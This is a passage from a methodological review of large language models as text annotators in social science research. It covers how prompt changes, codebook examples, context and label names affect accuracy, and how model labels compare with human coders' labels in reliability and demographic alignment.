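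| Change to the prompt | Toxicity | Sentiment | Stance between tweets | News frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the labels | +3.7 | not tested | −0.3 | +14.6 |
| Asking for an explanation | −0.1 | −9.9 | +4.1 | −12.1 |
| Asking for probabilities | −5.4 | −10.5 | −16.4 | −14.2 |
| Shortening the wording | −4.2 | +3.5 | −3.4 | −5.5 |

Asking ChatGPT to explain its labels lowered its accuracy on the film reviews and raised the share it labelled neutral from 20% to 54%. Crowd workers had labelled 18% neutral. A researcher who asked for explanations only to make the labels easier to check would therefore have changed many of them.

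Changing the prompt also can't make a model good at a task it does poorly. ChatGPT's accuracy averaged 62% on the pairs of tweets and 71% on toxicity, but always choosing the most common label would have scored 84% and 83%. A change that helps one model can also make another almost unusable. When definitions were added to the prompt, the share of headlines for which Google's PaLM 2 gave a usable label fell from 40% to less than 1%.

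The layout of a codebook also matters. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, rewrote three political science codebooks so that each label's definition, clarifications and any examples had their own headings. Mistral 7B's F1 rose from 0.51 to 0.65 on reports of American protests and from 0.44 to 0.53 on reports of political violence in Pakistan. On sentences from party manifestos, which had up to 142 possible labels, F1 stayed at about 0.15.

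### When examples help

In *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on four tasks, with and without the examples from the human coders' codebooks. The models rated how far speakers in EU Council debates approved of a proposal, judged whether speeches in the European Parliament made the effects of climate change seem near or distant, labelled economic news as positive or negative, and sorted speeches in New Zealand's parliament by topic.

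Examples raised DeepSeek R1's average F1 by about 0.05 and made little difference to three models. They lowered the scores of GPT OSS and Qwen 3, the two that had done best without them, by 0.04 and 0.03. The largest gain was on the climate speeches, where DeepSeek R1 went from 0.39 to 0.68. That task has three nested questions, and examples may have clarified how they fit together. But only about 110 of the 1,037 sentences mention an environmental impact, and only about 45 reach the third question, so a few sentences can change the score a lot. The models also ran at temperatures between 0.6 and 1, which makes the smaller differences harder to trust.

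The choice of examples in the prompt also matters. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* on datasets that Halterman and Keith had prepared. For each text they wanted to label, they searched the training texts for the most similar ones. Adding these to the prompt alongside the codebook raised Mistral 7B's F1 from 0.55 to 0.77 on violence in Pakistan and from 0.40 to 0.55 on manifestos, but only from 0.66 to 0.68 on protests. Examples chosen at random lowered the score in every comparison.

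Most of that gain didn't require a language model. Mishra and colleagues also gave each text the most common label among its nearest neighbours, without any prompt, and this recovered between 74% and 93% of the improvement on violence and manifestos. The similar texts helped mainly because people had already labelled them. This method requires thousands of labelled texts, which would also be enough to train a classifier.

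Giving a model a few examples can also reverse its bias. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which a model labelled comments for appeals to authority, a category in moral foundations theory. Without examples, the model used the label 96% more often than people did, and with examples it used the label 38% less often than they did.

Examples are therefore most likely to help when the model does badly without them, when the task follows conventions that are hard to put into words, and when the examples closely resemble the texts to be labelled. If the model already does well, there is less to gain from examples, and researchers should check that adding them doesn't make the labels worse.

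### Roles, step-by-step reasoning and model size

*Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends that prompts state the context, the question and the limits on the answer. It also discusses having the model work step by step. Many researchers begin the prompt by telling the model it is an expert. McLaren and colleagues tested the expert role and step-by-step reasoning, and found no reliable benefit from either.

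On the climate speeches, asking for reasoning raised Llama 3.1's F1 from 0.57 to 0.64, while assigning the expert role lowered it to 0.23. On economic news, asking DeepSeek R1 for reasoning lowered its score from 0.71 to 0.47, perhaps because the model already produces reasoning by default.

Bigger models weren't always better, either. GPT OSS, with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), tied for the best average, ahead of three models with 70 billion or more. In the DeepSeek R1 family, the 8-billion version did better than all the larger ones. The developer had built the versions on different base models, though this wasn't clear from their names. A different model came first on each of the four tasks, so a researcher can't use a general ranking to choose a model for a particular task.

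The advice to define the labels holds up when they have a technical meaning and the model can handle a long prompt. The advice to ask for a label instead of a set of probabilities also holds up. Rating scales can still work, though: the models that scored manifestos from 1 to 7 for Benoit and colleagues agreed well with experts on most issues. McLaren and colleagues suggest comparing models on a human-labelled sample first, then testing examples in the prompt, and trying other prompt styles only if the results are still poor. They also advise keeping some labelled texts aside for a final test. This matters because the best score from 20 prompts is partly due to luck.

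Some difficulties remain however well the researcher words the prompt. The text may lack information the label depends on, the researcher may use a word in an unusual sense, the writer may only imply the meaning, or the reference label may come from evidence the annotator never saw.

### Information outside the text

"We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" could be a promise of help or a threat, depending on who wrote it. A reader may also need to know the date, the target or the message a post replies to. Missing context like this may be one reason GPT-3.5's accuracy varied so much between topics in Zhu and colleagues' COVID data.

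Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, tested how attributing a statement to a party affects the label that models give it. They repeated an experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, in which ten human coders labelled 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos. Two GPT and two Llama models labelled each statement as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration, once without a party name and once with each of four party names. For example, the statement "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might begin "We Greens" in one version and name the far-right Freedom Party in another.

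The Greens' name made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to label a statement positive, and the Freedom Party's name made them 17.2 points more likely to label it negative. The human coders had shifted in the same directions for these two parties. The names of the centre-left and centre-right parties also affected the models' labels, but had not affected the human coders'. Party names still affected the models' labels when the models were told to ignore the party.

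The party names had no consistent effect on another 200 statements, mostly about less divisive subjects. So the models seem to have used what they had learned about each party's position on immigration, rather than treating some parties' statements as more positive on every subject.

Whether the shift is a mistake depends on what the label is meant to measure. If a researcher wants to know what the writer meant, the party is useful evidence. If the label should describe only what the sentence expresses, as in Burnham's definition of stance, the same words should get the same label whoever wrote them. If the label changed with the party, a study of how differently parties write about immigration would find differences that the model had added.

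The experiment measures how much context changes the labels, not whether it makes them more accurate. To test accuracy, experts would need to label each text with the full context, and researchers would need to score the same model against those labels with and without the context. Ornstein and colleagues' results on tweets about the Supreme Court suggest that context could improve accuracy a lot, but GPT-3's prompt contained labelled examples as well as a summary of the ruling, so its score doesn't show how much the summary contributed.

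Web access doesn't necessarily give a model the context it lacks. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) included one model that could search the web, and it did no better than the others at labelling descriptions of rituals. Because it was a different model from the rest, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching. Still, a search may not find what an anthropologist knows about a particular village.

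Models may also lack background knowledge about people who rarely appear in their training data. Pita describes a study by Ashwin and colleagues in which four models labelled 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the 19 labels, the models' errors varied with characteristics of the people interviewed, such as whether they were refugees. A classifier trained on the human labels had this problem with only one label. Ashwin and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little about these groups, though they didn't test this explanation.

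### Definitions that depart from everyday words

The codebook for the Pakistani violence data reserves "riot" mainly for clashes that don't involve state forces, and lists a mob attack on police as a "violent political demonstration". In ordinary English, that attack would be a riot, so a model that relies on the everyday meaning will mislabel it even if it understands the report perfectly. Similarly, GPT-4 failed to find "exemplars" in news tweets when its prompt didn't define the word.

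Halterman and Keith tested whether models apply the written definitions or rely on the labels' names. When they replaced the names in the Pakistani codebook with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B did worse, although the definitions were still there. The scores also fell when the researchers paired each name with another label's definition.

Another test added a rule that a category doesn't apply to documents that discuss elephants, and inserted a sentence about elephants into the documents. A model passed if it rejected the category only when both the rule and the sentence were present, and the two models usually failed. The order of the categories also affected the labels, though it doesn't change what the categories mean.

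They found similar mistakes when they read Mistral's answers. It labelled a sentence in favour of education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category. It also labelled a protest a "rally" when that word appeared in the report, even though the event fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration.

Mishra and colleagues extended the swapping test to all three datasets, using ten rearrangements. The table shows how Mistral 7B labelled the texts, in per cent. "Original label" means the model gave the label people had used, even though the codebook in the prompt now paired that name with a different definition.

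| Texts | Label required by the new codebook | Original label | Another label | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American protests | 11 | 56 | 32 | 1 |
| Violence in Pakistan | 13 | 21 | 65 | 1 |
| Party manifestos | 3 | 30 | 58 | 9 |

Mistral matched the new codebook on the protests, which have eight possible labels, about as often as random guessing would have. But the test is extreme. A person who found the definition of an assassination under the heading "riot" would probably ask whether the codebook contained a mistake. The test shows that label names strongly influence the model's answers, but it doesn't show that the model would ignore a sensible clarification.

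After Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral and Llama on the human labels, both models scored higher on the ordinary task. But in the swapping test, they kept the original labels 5 to 29 percentage points more often than before and followed the new definitions no more reliably. A researcher who fine-tunes a model and later revises the codebook may therefore keep getting labels that fit the old version.

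*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested how well nine models labelled comments from datasets that define toxic, hateful or offensive language in different ways. Adding definitions or examples, or refining the prompt automatically, corrected only 34.8% of the errors the models made when given just the label's name. Models also tended to do better when their own account of what makes a comment toxic resembled the dataset's definition, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets.

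The same study, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), found that models do respond to definitions. When the researchers gave them a definition from a different dataset, the models labeled fewer comments toxic if it was narrow and more if it was broad. Their stated confidence stayed about the same, so it didn't show that the definition was wrong for the task.

These results would be consistent if a definition can widen or narrow what a model labels as toxic but rarely gets it to use a word for something unrelated. If so, researchers should avoid using a familiar word for an unusual construct. Someone studying only clashes between civilians could call them "civilian clashes" instead of "riots".

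Some apparent failures to follow a codebook are faults in the codebook itself. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes sorting a model's errors into those caused by the model, doubtful reference labels, questions the codebook leaves open, and codebook defects that researchers can repair. The researchers revise the codebook only to repair those defects, then test the new version on texts they didn't use for the diagnosis.

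### Implied meaning

The only evaluative word in "Lovely, another rail strike" is positive. A reader has to know that people rarely welcome strikes to infer that the writer is annoyed. People can express suicidal thoughts, contempt and policy positions just as indirectly.

In Goodall and colleagues' study of rituals, models scored much lower when they had to infer the answer. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, looked for 115 features in 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. The best models had F1 scores above 0.60 on features that ethnographers usually state outright, such as dancing or the fact that a ritual is a funeral. Scores were below 0.30 on features that call for interpretation, such as how much psychological discomfort the participants felt.

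Implied meaning doesn't explain all of this gap. Features with several possible labels were much harder than yes-or-no ones, whatever their subject, and longer descriptions also lowered the scores. A single expert supplied the reference labels for nearly all of these features, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have agreed.

A smaller dataset helps with that problem, because two people had independently looked for six kinds of synchronised behaviour in the same descriptions. The models did better on the features on which the two people agreed more, with a correlation of 0.61. The two agreed almost perfectly on whether participants sang together (a kappa of 0.92), and poorly on whether they moved together in some other way (0.25). But even on singing, the models' F1 averaged only 0.57. Ambiguity in the texts explains some of the models' errors, but the models also missed or wrongly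 reported things on which people agreed.

A model can do well on ordinary texts without making the inference. Pita describes an experiment by McCoy and colleagues on BERT and similar models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Sentences that share most of their words usually follow from each other, so a model can often answer correctly just by checking for shared words. The researchers wrote pairs for which this shortcut fails. For example, "The lawyer who advised the banker resigned" contains the words "the banker resigned" but doesn't imply that the banker did. The models got fewer than 10% of these pairs right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

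Those models are much older than today's chatbots and the task wasn't sarcasm, so the study is useful mainly for its method. A similar test of sarcasm would pair each sarcastic post with a sincere one in nearly the same words, so that an annotator couldn't score well by reacting to cheerful vocabulary. Niu and Zhang's study is more relevant. It found that GPT-4o-mini labelled stance less accurately as texts required more inference, but its scale didn't separate implied meaning from missing background knowledge.

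### Reference labels made from unseen evidence

Sometimes the people who made the reference labels had evidence that the model didn't get. Reiss's human coders labelled web pages from screenshots, where a masthead and a column of headlines make a news site easy to recognise. GPT-3.5 received only the extracted text, including menus and other clutter, so Reiss didn't score it against the human labels. Amin and colleagues' personality test had the same problem because its labels were based on video.

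One way to check for this problem is to see whether people do better with the same text. Pita reports that Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judge how attracted the daters were to each other. The ratings correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the pairs later exchanged contact details, while ChatGPT and the people agreed with each other more closely, at 0.21 to 0.35.

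People also did badly, so a weak model can't be the whole explanation. Transcripts leave out much of what signals attraction on a date, such as tone of voice and eye contact. But the raters and ChatGPT also misread some of what the transcripts included, treating negative words as signs of rejection when in these conversations they were weakly associated with attraction.

The model may also not see all the rules the human coders used. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reconstructed codebooks from the published articles, with GPT-5.5 as a drafting aid, because most of the studies it replicated hadn't published the originals. McLaren and colleagues also pieced together three of their four codebooks from appendices and supplementary files. If the original coders agreed in a meeting to treat a certain kind of case as neutral but didn't write it down, a model that follows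 the published description will be marked wrong on every such case.

### What stronger models can fix

Some researchers might object that most of this evidence comes from small or old models, and that the best models no longer have trouble with context. Halterman and Keith tested models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and Mishra and colleagues mainly tested models with 7 and 8 billion. In Törnberg's study, even GPT-4 could draw on a great deal of context, for example by linking Down Syndrome Awareness Month with opposition to abortion. The Austrian experiment also shows that models contain rough information about where parties stand on immigration, but *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) reports that language models can put parties in order even when they can't place them correctly on a scale.

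Better models can help most with labels that depend on implied meaning, because all the information required is in the text or is common knowledge. In Ibrahim and Zaki's tests, the best scores for figurative language and implicit hate rose sharply between 2023 and 2026.

A newer model can also supply some of the missing background, since its training data may cover a public quarrel between a politician and a broadcaster, for example. But if a private message is a reply, the researcher has to include the earlier message, and the model needs a way to look up events that took place after its training. Extra background can also lead to wrong labels when the label should depend on the words alone, as the party names showed.

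Stronger models may follow a long codebook more faithfully, but they can't follow unusual definitions that the researcher left out of it. This may be why the newer models in Ibrahim and Zaki's tests still did so badly on empathy, if the experts' categories differ from everyday usage, as Ziems and colleagues suspected.

A transcript does not include facial expressions or tone of voice, so a model cannot recover them by reading it better. A stronger model may still score higher on labels that depend on these cues by finding words that tend to go with those labels, but it would be predicting the labels from associations instead of observing what the human coders observed.

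Before concluding that a model is the cause of low scores, a researcher can give a careful person exactly what the model received, with no screenshots, earlier messages or spoken advice from the original coders. If that person also disagrees with the reference labels, a more expensive model is unlikely to solve the problem. The researcher should first add the missing context, rewrite the definition or find better reference labels.

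## People and models applying the same codebook

Several studies give people and models the same codebook and texts, without treating anyone's labels as the correct answers. They test whether a model's labels differ from people's labels more than people's labels differ from one another's. Within a single project, giving a careful person exactly what the model received is also a useful check.

### Fourteen labels from political science

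For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the doctoral students Nakamura, Tan and Yean took one yes-or-no label from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts at random from each study's collection. All three labelled every text without discussing hard cases or looking anything up. Thirteen models, dating from May 2024 (Mistral 7B) to April 2026 (GPT-5.5), then labelled the same texts using the same codebooks. The table shows how closely the three students agreed.

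| Label | Agreement between two people | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 98.7% | 0.87 |
| Taxes | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| Fiscal policy | 88.0% | 0.73 |
| Finance | 86.0% | 0.64 |
| Moral rhetoric | 84.7% | 0.46 |
| Climate security | 87.3% | 0.43 |
| Gun control | 72.0% | 0.41 |
| Western dysfunction | 88.7% | 0.39 |
| Fund allocation | 85.3% | 0.38 |
| Commercial issues | 90.0% | 0.37 |
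| Art of rulership | 75.3% | 0.36 |
| Adversary's domestic politics | 64.0% | 0.27 |
| Smoking ban enforcement | 70.0% | 0.22 |
| Emotive rhetoric | 53.3% | −0.02 |

Only the top three values reach 0.67, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Some values are low because the label is rare. Two people agreed slightly more often on Western dysfunction than on finance, but so few texts mentioned Western dysfunction that they would have agreed on most texts by chance.

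On the seven more reliable labels, alpha among the people averaged 0.61. Alpha between models and people averaged 0.47 to 0.64 for twelve of the thirteen models and was lower for Mistral 7B. On the other seven labels, alpha averaged 0.28 among the people and 0.29 to 0.44 between the same twelve models and people. Nakamura and colleagues call these levels comparable, which is fair for the better models, but the lowest of the twelve averages on the more reliable labels, 0.47, is well below the people's 0.61.

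### Whether the disagreements fall on the same texts

A model can agree with human coders as often as they agree with each other and still be badly biased. Suppose two people each label 80% of yes-or-no texts correctly and make unrelated mistakes, so that they agree on 68%. A model might be always wrong about posts by one party's supporters, who wrote a fifth of the texts, and always right about the rest. It would also agree with each person on 68%, but any comparison of the parties based on its labels would be worthless.

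Nakamura and colleagues also ran a test that would detect that model. They set one person's labels aside, sorted the texts by whether the other two people agreed, and measured how often the models matched that person. On the more reliable labels, the models matched on 89% of texts when the other two people agreed and 66% when they didn't. On the less reliable labels, the figures were 81% and 65%. The biased model in the example would have scored the same on both groups of texts, because its errors are unrelated to whether people disagree.

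The models also disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided people. On the more reliable labels, two randomly drawn answers from the 13 models would differ 7.5% of the time where people were unanimous and 25% where they were split. Still, the models contradicted the third person on 11% to 19% of the texts on which the other two agreed. Some of those cases may be that person's slips, and others may be systematic mistakes by the models.

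To see whether expertise would settle the difficult cases, the team recruited five specialists with doctorates, two for climate security and three for fiscal policy. Each specialist labelled 20 texts, 10 on which the models had agreed most and 10 on which they had agreed least. The team also paid 165 Americans on a crowdsourcing platform to label texts chosen in the same way for all 14 studies. The table shows how often two annotators gave the same label in the two studies that the specialists labelled.

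| Pair of annotators | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Two doctoral students | 93% | 60% |
| Two models | 99% | 57% |
| A specialist and a model | 90% | 56% |
| Two crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

The models' figures drop in the last column because its texts were selected for the models' disagreement. The specialists' answers played no part in that selection, yet their figure also drops, to 60%, which is not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Each column has only 20 texts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the specialists clearly found the texts in the last column harder too.

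The crowd workers agreed on only 60% of the easy texts, where almost everyone else gave the same label, so carelessness probably caused most of their disagreement there. Across the 14 studies, the crowd workers agreed with the doctoral students less than the models did. This is consistent with Gilardi and colleagues' finding that a model labeled texts more accurately than crowd workers when both were scored against an answer key.

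### A clearer codebook, and a low bar

People agreed poorly on whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, with an alpha of about 0.27. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for this label with clearer definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When the people and models labelled the texts again, alpha among the people rose to 0.64, and alpha between the people and several of the models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B got worse, perhaps because small models have trouble with longer instructions.

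The people's improvement is hard to interpret because the same three people wrote the new rules and had already labelled the texts once. They may have understood things about the rules that they didn't write down. The models had only the written rules, so the gains among the larger models are better evidence that the wording helped, though this was only one label out of 14.

The main weakness of the study is its human standard. The three coders had no training or practice with the codebooks, so the results compare models with attentive beginners. The coders acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. Where the three coders agreed least, the models had little consensus to match. On emotive rhetoric, the coders agreed slightly less than chance would predict. The samples are also small, and when only about ten texts in 100 qualify for a label, changing one answer can move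 alpha a lot. All 14 tasks used yes-or-no labels, so the study provides little evidence about scales or long lists of categories.

The team partly addressed these objections by repeating the comparison on three datasets with detailed codebooks from other researchers. One was the 12-category set of reports of political violence in Pakistan, where Halterman and Keith's small models had relied heavily on the labels' names. On this task, the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the original labels more closely (alphas of 0.64 and 0.67) than the three untrained students did (0.46 on average). However, the dataset dates from 2015, and its labels may have been in the models' training data.

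### Thirty-three researchers and eight model variants

Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, used many more people and far fewer texts. They asked 33 researchers from 18 European countries, most with doctorates, to rate 100 English sentences, 25 each for sentiment, political leaning, emotional intensity and sarcasm. Seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, rated the same sentences. An eighth variant used GPT-4o with a prompt built around several interacting agents.

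Reliability on sentiment and political leaning was high among the people and higher for most of the models. Many of the sentences were unambiguous, such as one saying that the writer hated everything about a product. Real posts are rarely this clear, so researchers can't infer much about them from the high agreement here.

The models again rated emotional intensity more consistently than the people did, but the people gave significantly higher ratings. Switching from people to a model partway through a project would therefore make emotions appear to become less intense.

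People and models were both unreliable on sarcasm. One of the sentences meant to be plainly sarcastic was "You've really outdone yourself this time", which someone could say sincerely to a friend who had cooked an excellent dinner. A reader who doesn't know the context has to guess, and having a doctorate or using a larger model doesn't provide that context.

### Labels set by three models

ContentBench gives almost the opposite result on sarcasm. Haman's test set contains 1,000 short posts about academic research, each given the same label by three models. The five possible labels are sarcastic critique, genuine critique, genuine praise, neutral query and procedural statement. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts and then labelled them along with Claude Opus 4.1.

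The best low-cost models matched 97% to 99% of these labels and cost a few dollars per 50,000 posts. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched 79.6% on the half of the set with equal numbers of each label. The other half consists of sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo had mislabelled. Several low-cost models recognised all of them, but Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, recognised 4%.

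In one of these sarcastic posts, the writer praises a study for its exceptional robustness and then mentions that the finding vanishes if a single participant is left out. A reader who knows some statistics can recognize the sarcasm from the post alone, which wasn't possible with the sentence about outdoing yourself. The two studies are consistent if models are now good at recognizing sarcasm from clues in the text, but nobody is good at recognizing sarcasm that depends on the situation.

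Requiring all three models to agree also removes cases that test a codebook hardest, since in the data of Nakamura and colleagues, the texts on which models disagree are often the ones specialists also disagree on. In the balanced half of ContentBench, though, the rule removed only 18 of 518 candidates. Most of the selection had happened earlier, through a prompt for posts with a single main point that a person would find easy to interpret.

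Haman accordingly limits the claim to clearly classifiable posts. The 99% shows that cheap models can reproduce expensive models' labels on such posts.

### Two conditions for reliable coding

Economists often let participants in an experiment message each other, then pay research assistants to code the messages. Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, propose two conditions for using models instead. The models' coding must differ from the assistants' no more than two separate human codings differ from each other, and the analysis must lead to the same conclusions with either set of labels.

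Three models each coded messages from three published experiments five times, and the most common answer became the label. Three new research assistants coded the same messages using the same materials. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.750 between the models and the new assistants, compared with 0.682 between the new assistants and the original coders. This comparison favors the models because the original coders had followed different procedures in each paper, whereas the models and the new assistants had the same instructions and number of coders. A second team of assistants with the same instructions would have been a stricter standard.

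The second condition is necessary because research assistants make mistakes too. A model that imitates them imperfectly can agree with them closely and still be less accurate than they are about what the messages meant. In one of the experiments, a player could promise to cooperate before the other decided whether to trust them, and the paper found that promises led to better outcomes. That finding held with the new assistants' labels (a z-statistic of 3.61) and with the models' labels (4.68). The main conclusions of the other two papers also held, though some statistical details did not at first.

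Some of the failures occurred because players who chat for several rounds invent shorthand, which the human coders picked up but the models misread. After Baranski and colleagues explained the terms in the prompt, agreement became substantial on the category where it had been lowest, and all the published results held. They found the problem only because people had also coded the messages. Using more models helped a little, but rerunning the same model hardly helped. As in the political science study, the remaining disagreements tended to involve messages that the human coders also disagreed on.

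### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 texts. For ordinary labels it works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each text, count how many of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the model, and how many gave the same label as the person left out.
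2. Calculate the share of texts on which the model did at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
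4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

A pass doesn't mean that the model was better than the people. If an expert does at least as well as the model on 85% of texts, and the model does at least as well as the expert on 75%, the model can still win the comparison. The test allows it a 20-point shortfall, so it only has to be reliably above 65%, even if it matches the other experts' opinions less closely than this expert does. Researchers who want to claim that the model is superior would have to remove that allowance.

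The test corrects a common mistake, which is to judge a model's accuracy without considering how often people agree with each other. In one dataset, people chose among 16 kinds of relationship between two words, and any two of them agreed only a third of the time. GPT-4o matched the majority on 38% of those items and passed. In another, experts compared pairs of chatbot conversations and agreed with each other on 66%. GPT-4o matched their majority on 68% and failed, though with only 120 items the test had little statistical power to detect a model good enough to pass.

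On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with at least one type of prompt. Results also varied between labels within a dataset. When judging the emotional support that chatbots had offered to queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but all of them failed on four of the other nine aspects. Passing on one label therefore doesn't justify using a model for other labels in the same codebook.

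The test requires a record of who gave each label, which many datasets lack. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version without that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each text, replaces one with the model's label, and compares alpha before and after. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If alpha among people is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and may rise by 0.04, so alpha after the replacement must be reliably above 0.56.

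Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 35% of the combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the best prompt for each combination after seeing the results raised this to 47%. All the text models passed on a dataset of restaurant reviews, and none passed on one about persuasion.

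No model passed on a dataset about loneliness either, where the human coders had an alpha of 0.90. Replacing one human label in three with a model's lowered alpha to 0.61 at best. This is an exception to the pattern in the political science study. Recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, did badly on a task that people found easy, so ambiguity can't account for their errors.

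A test based on human agreement is uninformative when people barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when alpha among people was below 0.1, but never when it was higher. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. All 14 political science labels except emotive rhetoric meet that threshold.

### Mistakes, unclear rules and different readers

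When two coders disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, the codebook may not cover the case, or both labels may be reasonable. The crowd workers who disagreed about easy texts were probably careless. Rewriting the codebook removed much of the disagreement about domestic politics, so the original probably didn't cover some of those cases. Specialists still disagreed about some texts on climate and fiscal policy, where more than one label may be reasonable.

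Nakamura and colleagues conclude that human labels shouldn't automatically take precedence when a model disagrees. They suggest reporting a range for how common a label is, instead of forcing a decision on every ambiguous text. If 300 of 1,000 texts clearly fit the label and another 100 are ambiguous, the label's share is between 30% and 40%. In a large collection, disagreement among models can help estimate how many texts are ambiguous, provided people check a random sample. If a large share are ambiguous, the range may be too wide to be useful.

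In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Khatri and colleagues (2026) consider very high agreement unrealistic for psychological constructs, and warn that tuning a model to agree with coders more than the text allows can teach it those coders' quirks. To estimate how far a model could still improve, they have two more people label a sample and compare their error rates with the model's. If the people are one step off the reference label on 20% of texts and the model on 30%, their formula attributes 12 of those 30 points to the task and 18 to the model.

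The formula is a rough guide at best. If the people and the model were each one step off on 20% of texts, it would still attribute half of the model's errors to the model. It also uses only the totals, so it gives the same result whether the people and the model mislabeled the same texts or entirely different ones.

Calling a text ambiguous too readily is risky, because a text that confuses everybody may still have a correct label that someone with more context could supply. People and models can also misread a text in the same way. Mistakes are therefore possible both when people and models agree on a label and when the same texts divide human coders and models alike.

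Some constructs, however, may have no single correct label. Whether a comment is offensive depends partly on who is reading it, whereas a tweet's stance on a carbon tax depends on the tweet and the researcher's definition. A majority label for offensiveness therefore records the view of whichever group supplied the most annotators. The alternative annotator test also favors the majority view. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, an annotator who always gives the majority's answer gets the best possible score.

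### Whose labels the models resemble

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared 23 open-weight models with groups of American annotators who had rated, on five-point scales, how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. They compared the full spread of each group's ratings, because two groups can have the same average while one is moderate and the other is split between extremes. When the prompt included no demographic information, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators, and about equally close to those of men and women.

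The racial gap was modest in the instruction-tuned models, which follow prompts as a chatbot does. Their ratings were closer to White annotators' ratings than to Black annotators' by 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly equivalent to moving a fifth of the ratings by one step. The gap was 0.089 in the corresponding models without that tuning.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) reported more reassuring results in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, which compared more than 75,000 labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash with individual annotators' labels on four datasets. The models' estimated probabilities of agreeing with one demographic group over another were all between 0.46 and 0.55, and the favoured group changed from one dataset to the next. How much people disagreed about a text predicted whether the models agreed with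 an annotator far better than the annotator's demographics did.

The two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Both used the same ratings of offensive comments and polite emails, and on those Brown and colleagues also found that the models tended to agree more with white annotators. But Brown and colleagues counted exact matches and grouped all non-white annotators together, which could hide differences that Occhipinti and colleagues measured separately for Black and Asian annotators. On a third dataset, about toxic posts, the models agreed more with non-white annotators. A researcher therefore can't assume that a model will agree more with the majority group on every task, or that it will agree equally with all groups.

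Telling the model to answer as a member of a particular group has worked badly as a remedy. In the tests by Occhipinti and colleagues, such prompts moved the models' ratings towards those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, most of all for offensiveness. One comment complained about politicians telling women what to do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When told to answer as a woman, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model assigned 84% probability to "not offensive at all". Four raters are too few to prove anything by themselves, but the example shows how a persona prompt can reduce a group's differing opinions to one.

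*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) compared human annotators with models playing personas, using a corpus of about 136,000 labels from more than 8,000 MTurk workers. The corpus records traits, such as religion and sexuality, of the annotators and of the people each post attacked. For each trait, the researchers compared how annotators with and without it labeled the same posts. This measures whether one group sees more hate than another without deciding which group is right. They found widespread differences between human groups. Small open models playing the corresponding personas also showed differences, but not the same ones, so they couldn't replace people missing from the sample.

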